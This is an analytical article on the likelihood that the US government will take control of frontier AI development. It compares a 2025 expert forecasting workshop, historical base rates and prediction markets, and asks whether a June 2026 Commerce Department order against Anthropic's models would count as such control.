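On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He announced it after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The task force has no known power over any company's training, weights or releases. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter. The task force cannot give itself legal powers, but Clayton could become influential by coordinating departments that already have them, such as Commerce, which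 administers export controls.

Trump's statements on AI regulation in November were mixed. Early in the month, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

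The two statements are compatible if Trump wants to be able to intervene without binding rules, which is roughly how his administration behaved in June. Formal regulation would restrict officials as well as AI companies, because officials would have to apply published standards and defend their decisions. Under the current approach, officials can block one company's model and negotiate privately over another's.

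## What forecasters say, and how they define the question

Since 2024, forecasters and traders have estimated the chance that the government will take control of frontier AI at anywhere from 10% to 78%. The estimates vary largely because they refer to different events, from a formal veto over new models to federal ownership of a company. All of them were made before June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

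### Base rates from past inventions

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar past cases. Bill Anderson-Samways, who later helped run the 2025 forecasting workshop, listed fewer than 30 important innovations made between 1886 and 2023, such as the computer and the first synthetic virus. The US government controlled about 28% of them, if control means making at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology.

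The government controlled 35% of the innovations made during the world wars and the Cold War, and 19% of those made in peacetime. It also controlled three of the eight most expensive projects (38%), compared with 24% of the cheaper ones. Rivalry with China and the cost of training AI are therefore both reasons to estimate somewhat above 28%. But reclassifying just one of the eight expensive projects would change the 38% to 25% or 50%.

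Some of the classifications are doubtful. The airplane counts as a private invention because the Wright brothers worked without the government. A reader objected that Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were building planes for the government by the Second World War, and that by the same logic AI would count as private because academics invented neural networks decades ago. The reply was that nobody knows which stage will matter most for AGI, so it is reasonable for a list to mix early breakthroughs with later development as an approximation. That may be enough for a rough starting point, but frontier AI is already a private industry, so the airplane's later history may be a better guide than its invention.

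*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* covers 35 technologies developed in the United States, which Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney assembled for the workshop and sorted into five groups. The government led 78% of the megaprojects, which each cost more than 0.1% of GDP. Its share was 63% for ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40% for general-purpose technologies and 23% for past AI systems.

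Frontier AI arguably belongs in all five groups, so the estimate depends largely on which group is used. The argument for using the megaproject figure is that governments can afford more than any company, but private investors have so far paid for frontier AI. When Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave the groups equal weight, their statistical model gave an estimate of 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. The data included no nationalizations.

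### The 2025 workshop

Anderson-Samways and Delaney invited 26 people to a three-hour online workshop, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. Participants first wrote their estimates and reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. Next they looked at the historical data, discussed their disagreements and gave final estimates. They did not have to agree, and the organizers averaged their answers.

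The forecast was about a milestone called AIR-10, an AI system that makes leading researchers' work on algorithms ten times faster. In principle, a team with the system should achieve in one week what a team without recent AI achieves in ten. Participants assumed that someone in the United States would build the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035, then estimated the chance that a government-led project would do it. Someone who gives that assumption a 70% chance should put the chance of both events at about 24%, which is 70% of the 34% forecast.

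The 34% was an average, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Participants also gave a 90% confidence range for the answer an ideal forecaster with all the available information would give, and those ranges averaged 11% to 61%. They then divided their estimates among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Chance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more labs, public or private |
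| Private contractor | 9% | One company willingly signs a contract and does the work |
| Government lab | 4% | One lab that the government owns or manages does the work |
| Nationalization | 4% | A company starts the project and a government lab finishes it |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government forces one company to do the work |

Nationalization and legal compulsion together make up 7 of the 34 points, but the definitions allow for coercion in other categories too. If officials pressure a company into signing a contract, it still counts as a private contractor. If they nationalize a company before the project begins, the project counts as the work of a government lab. If Defense Secretary Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic had been about building AIR-10, and the company had given in and signed, the result would have counted as a voluntary contract.

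The main argument for a government-led project was national security, especially if China seemed to be catching up. Participants favored a consortium partly because the government would not want to pick a winner among several strong companies. One added that a consortium might need only coordination, so Congress would not have to approve huge spending. Others doubted that rival companies could work together.

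Four participants, however, expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because of free-market principles or a lack of expertise. Four thought that AIR-10 might arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government could organize a project. Three expected officials to acquire such a system only after a company had built it. Government labs are also far behind companies in computing power and talent, and employees of a nationalized company might resign in protest.

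Much of the disagreement is about whether officials will notice in time. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects rapid progress to frighten the government into acting, but several participants thought rapid progress would leave the government too little time to act. AIR-10 may not look alarming to outsiders, since it is a tool for AI researchers and not a weapon. One participant wrote, "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention."

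Participants estimated a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would run a government-led project, if there were one. The policy experts said 53% and the forecasters 40%. Those who expected military control pointed to the Pentagon's budget and the project's likely security purpose. Those who expected a civilian agency pointed out that the Energy Department has more supercomputers, and that military control might exclude the many foreign researchers at American labs. The organizers calculated a much higher figure, 77%, from historical data, but only after the workshop.

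Eight of the 11 participants raised their overall estimates because of the historical data, but mostly by small amounts. Their initial estimates explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones, and their ranges widened slightly. The organizers took this as a sign that the question is very hard to settle. Three hours may also have been too short to change many minds.

The organizers warned that only two studies support the accuracy of methods like these over such long periods. They also noted that the government might care more about later, more powerful systems. A project that built the first superintelligence but not the first AIR-10 would not count.

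The workshop also took place before the government's disputes with AI companies in 2026. Three participants argued that the political climate did not support nationalization, and three said the same about legal compulsion. That argument is weaker now that the Pentagon has threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company. But the 2026 disputes were over the use and release of finished models, so they provide less evidence about whether the government will take charge of training.

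### Forecasting sites, markets and surveys

Metaculus is a website where people submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, with no money at stake. In autumn 2025, 82 forecasters on its question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of any US AI company or project before 2029. On June 4, 2026, the forecast was 23%, with 111 forecasters. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic between those dates. Either forecasters did not see the blacklisting as a step towards control, or many of them did not update their answers.

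Two other Metaculus forecasts were lower. In June 2025, 18 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gave a 10% chance that, before 2028, officials would have formal power to veto the deployment of frontier AI. The workshop's organizers also cited a 2025 Metaculus forecast of a 13% chance that a "government project" would develop transformative AI. That is well below the workshop's 34%, but the milestones differ. The workshop also counted private labs working under federal direction, which Metaculus forecasters may not consider a government project.

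Kalshi, an exchange where people bet money on events, has a market on whether the government will take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030. A contract pays $1 if this happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. The price was 37 cents on March 18, 2026, according to the market-tracking site PredictMarketCap (2026), and 40 cents by early June, according to a similar site, Octagon AI (2026). Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts by then. In April the price fell from 43 to 34 cents and was back at 43 two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move.

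Kalshi treats ownership separately. Under its terms for bets on whether a government will take a stake in a company, shares count, and rights to buy shares later can also count. A purchase like the Intel stake could therefore settle such a bet.

Manifold's users write the questions and bet play money on them. Its market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gives separate probabilities for "hard" and "soft" nationalization by January 1, 2030. Hard nationalization means majority federal ownership and voting rights, or control so thorough that, for example, the government employs all the staff and owns all the company's research. In September 2025, traders put the chance of hard nationalization for any frontier AI company at 47%.

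Soft nationalization was at 78%, and its criteria are much easier to meet. The government must impose at least one control in at least two of three areas (management, operations and finance). A company would meet the criteria if it had to accept permanent federal liaisons with broad oversight powers and follow unusually strict cybersecurity rules. Neither measure would let officials stop a training run, take a copy of the weights or block a release.

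These prices had barely changed since January 2025, when the same Manifold market stood at 78% for soft nationalization and 45% for hard nationalization. Traders bet 735 more units of play money in those eight months, less than the 1,000 that the site offers a new user.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the largest recent survey of experts, which ran from May 19 to June 10 and covered restrictions on AI releases. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought that such voluntary restraint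 made government action less necessary.

### Would the June withdrawal count?

In everyday language the Commerce Department's June 12 order was an act of government control, but most of these forecasts would not count it.

| Forecast | Figure and date | Does the withdrawal count? |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop: government-led project builds the first AIR-10 | 34%, 2025 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute: restriction of an initial release by 2030 | 50%, May–June 2026 | No |
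| Metaculus: control of a company or project before 2029 | 23%, June 2026 | Depends on the meaning of "control" |
| Metaculus: formal veto power before 2028 | 10%, June 2025 | Depends on the meaning of "formal" |
| Kalshi: operational control before 2030 | 40%, June 2026 | Probably not |
| Manifold: soft nationalization by 2030 | 78%, September 2025 | No, but it may meet half of the test |
| Manifold: hard nationalization by 2030 | 47%, September 2025 | No |
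| Manifold: functional control of Anthropic by the end of 2027 | 14%, April 2026 | Arguable |
| Manifold: control of Anthropic or its technology before 2030 | 22%, September 2024 | Arguable |

The order came two days after the expert survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count it because Anthropic had already released the models. It might have counted if officials had issued it before the release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a harder case because the company limited the initial release itself, at the government's request. The institute said it would watch whether government action on that model met the criteria.

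The order was an export control on frontier AI, but it does not meet the criteria in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025). That forecast covered new controls on frontier AI development by July 31, 2026, and it counts only controls that apply broadly, which excludes an order against a single company.

Under Manifold's rules for soft nationalization, requiring government approval of any foreign customer qualifies as an operational measure. A trader could argue that the June order met this part of the test because it suspended access by foreign nationals. The test would still have required a measure from one of the other two categories, such as a permanent government liaison inside Anthropic.

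The two Manifold markets on Anthropic are even more open to argument. In *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, functional control includes the power to override the company's leaders on deploying models. The Commerce Department did override them, but the criteria exclude oversight "limited to regulatory compliance", which fairly describes enforcing export controls.

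Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* counts a forced shutdown of the company as taking control, even if officials have no formal authority inside it. Nobody shut Anthropic down, but its two most advanced models went off the market, and the criteria treat frontier models as major technologies. The market's creator promised to use "reasonable judgement" in such cases, so traders are partly betting on the creator's decision.

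Kalshi's wording is clearer. Officials stopped the sale of two products while Anthropic's managers kept running the company, which does not sound like operational control. As for a formal veto, the Commerce Department used a legal power to block deployment, but the president's executive order ten days earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### Why the numbers cannot be averaged

The nine figures in the table average about 35%, which is almost the same as the workshop's estimate, but only by coincidence. The figures are for different events (a veto, a consortium and a federal purchase), so their average is not the probability of any single event.

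Some of the differences between forecasts come from their deadlines. In June 2026, Metaculus put the chance at 23% by the end of 2028. If the risk stays constant from year to year, that is equivalent to about 30% by the end of 2029, the deadline for Kalshi's 40%. The extra year therefore explains about 7 of the 17 points between them. The other 10 could reflect the questions' different wording, but they could also be noise, since Kalshi's price had moved by 9 points in a day for no apparent reason.

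Other differences make little sense. A hard nationalization would almost certainly give the government operational control, so it should not be the more likely of the two. Yet Manifold's traders put hard nationalization at 47% in September 2025, while Kalshi's put operational control at 40% in June 2026. Manifold's prices also conflict with each other. In February 2025, Manifold showed a 42% chance that the government would nationalize a top US AI lab by 2030. That September, its market *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* was at 23%, even though government "ownership or control" of a lab would be enough for a yes. The extra year is unlikely to explain the gap.

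Traders have little reason to correct such mistakes here, though they would profit from doing so in a busy market. If a trader in June 2026 thought the true chance of operational control was 30%, a Kalshi contract paying $1 if it did not happen would be worth 70 cents to that trader on average, and it cost 62 cents. Since the trader might have to wait until the end of 2029 for the money, the expected return was about 3.5% a year before fees and any interest, with a substantial risk of losing everything. Manifold's traders have even less incentive because they cannot earn real money.

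Disputed wording can also raise a price. A trader might see a 15% chance of an unmistakable takeover and a 40% chance of something ambiguous, such as a longer version of the June withdrawal. If the trader thinks an ambiguous case has an even chance of counting, the right price is 35 cents, and 20 of those cents come from events that many people would not call a takeover.
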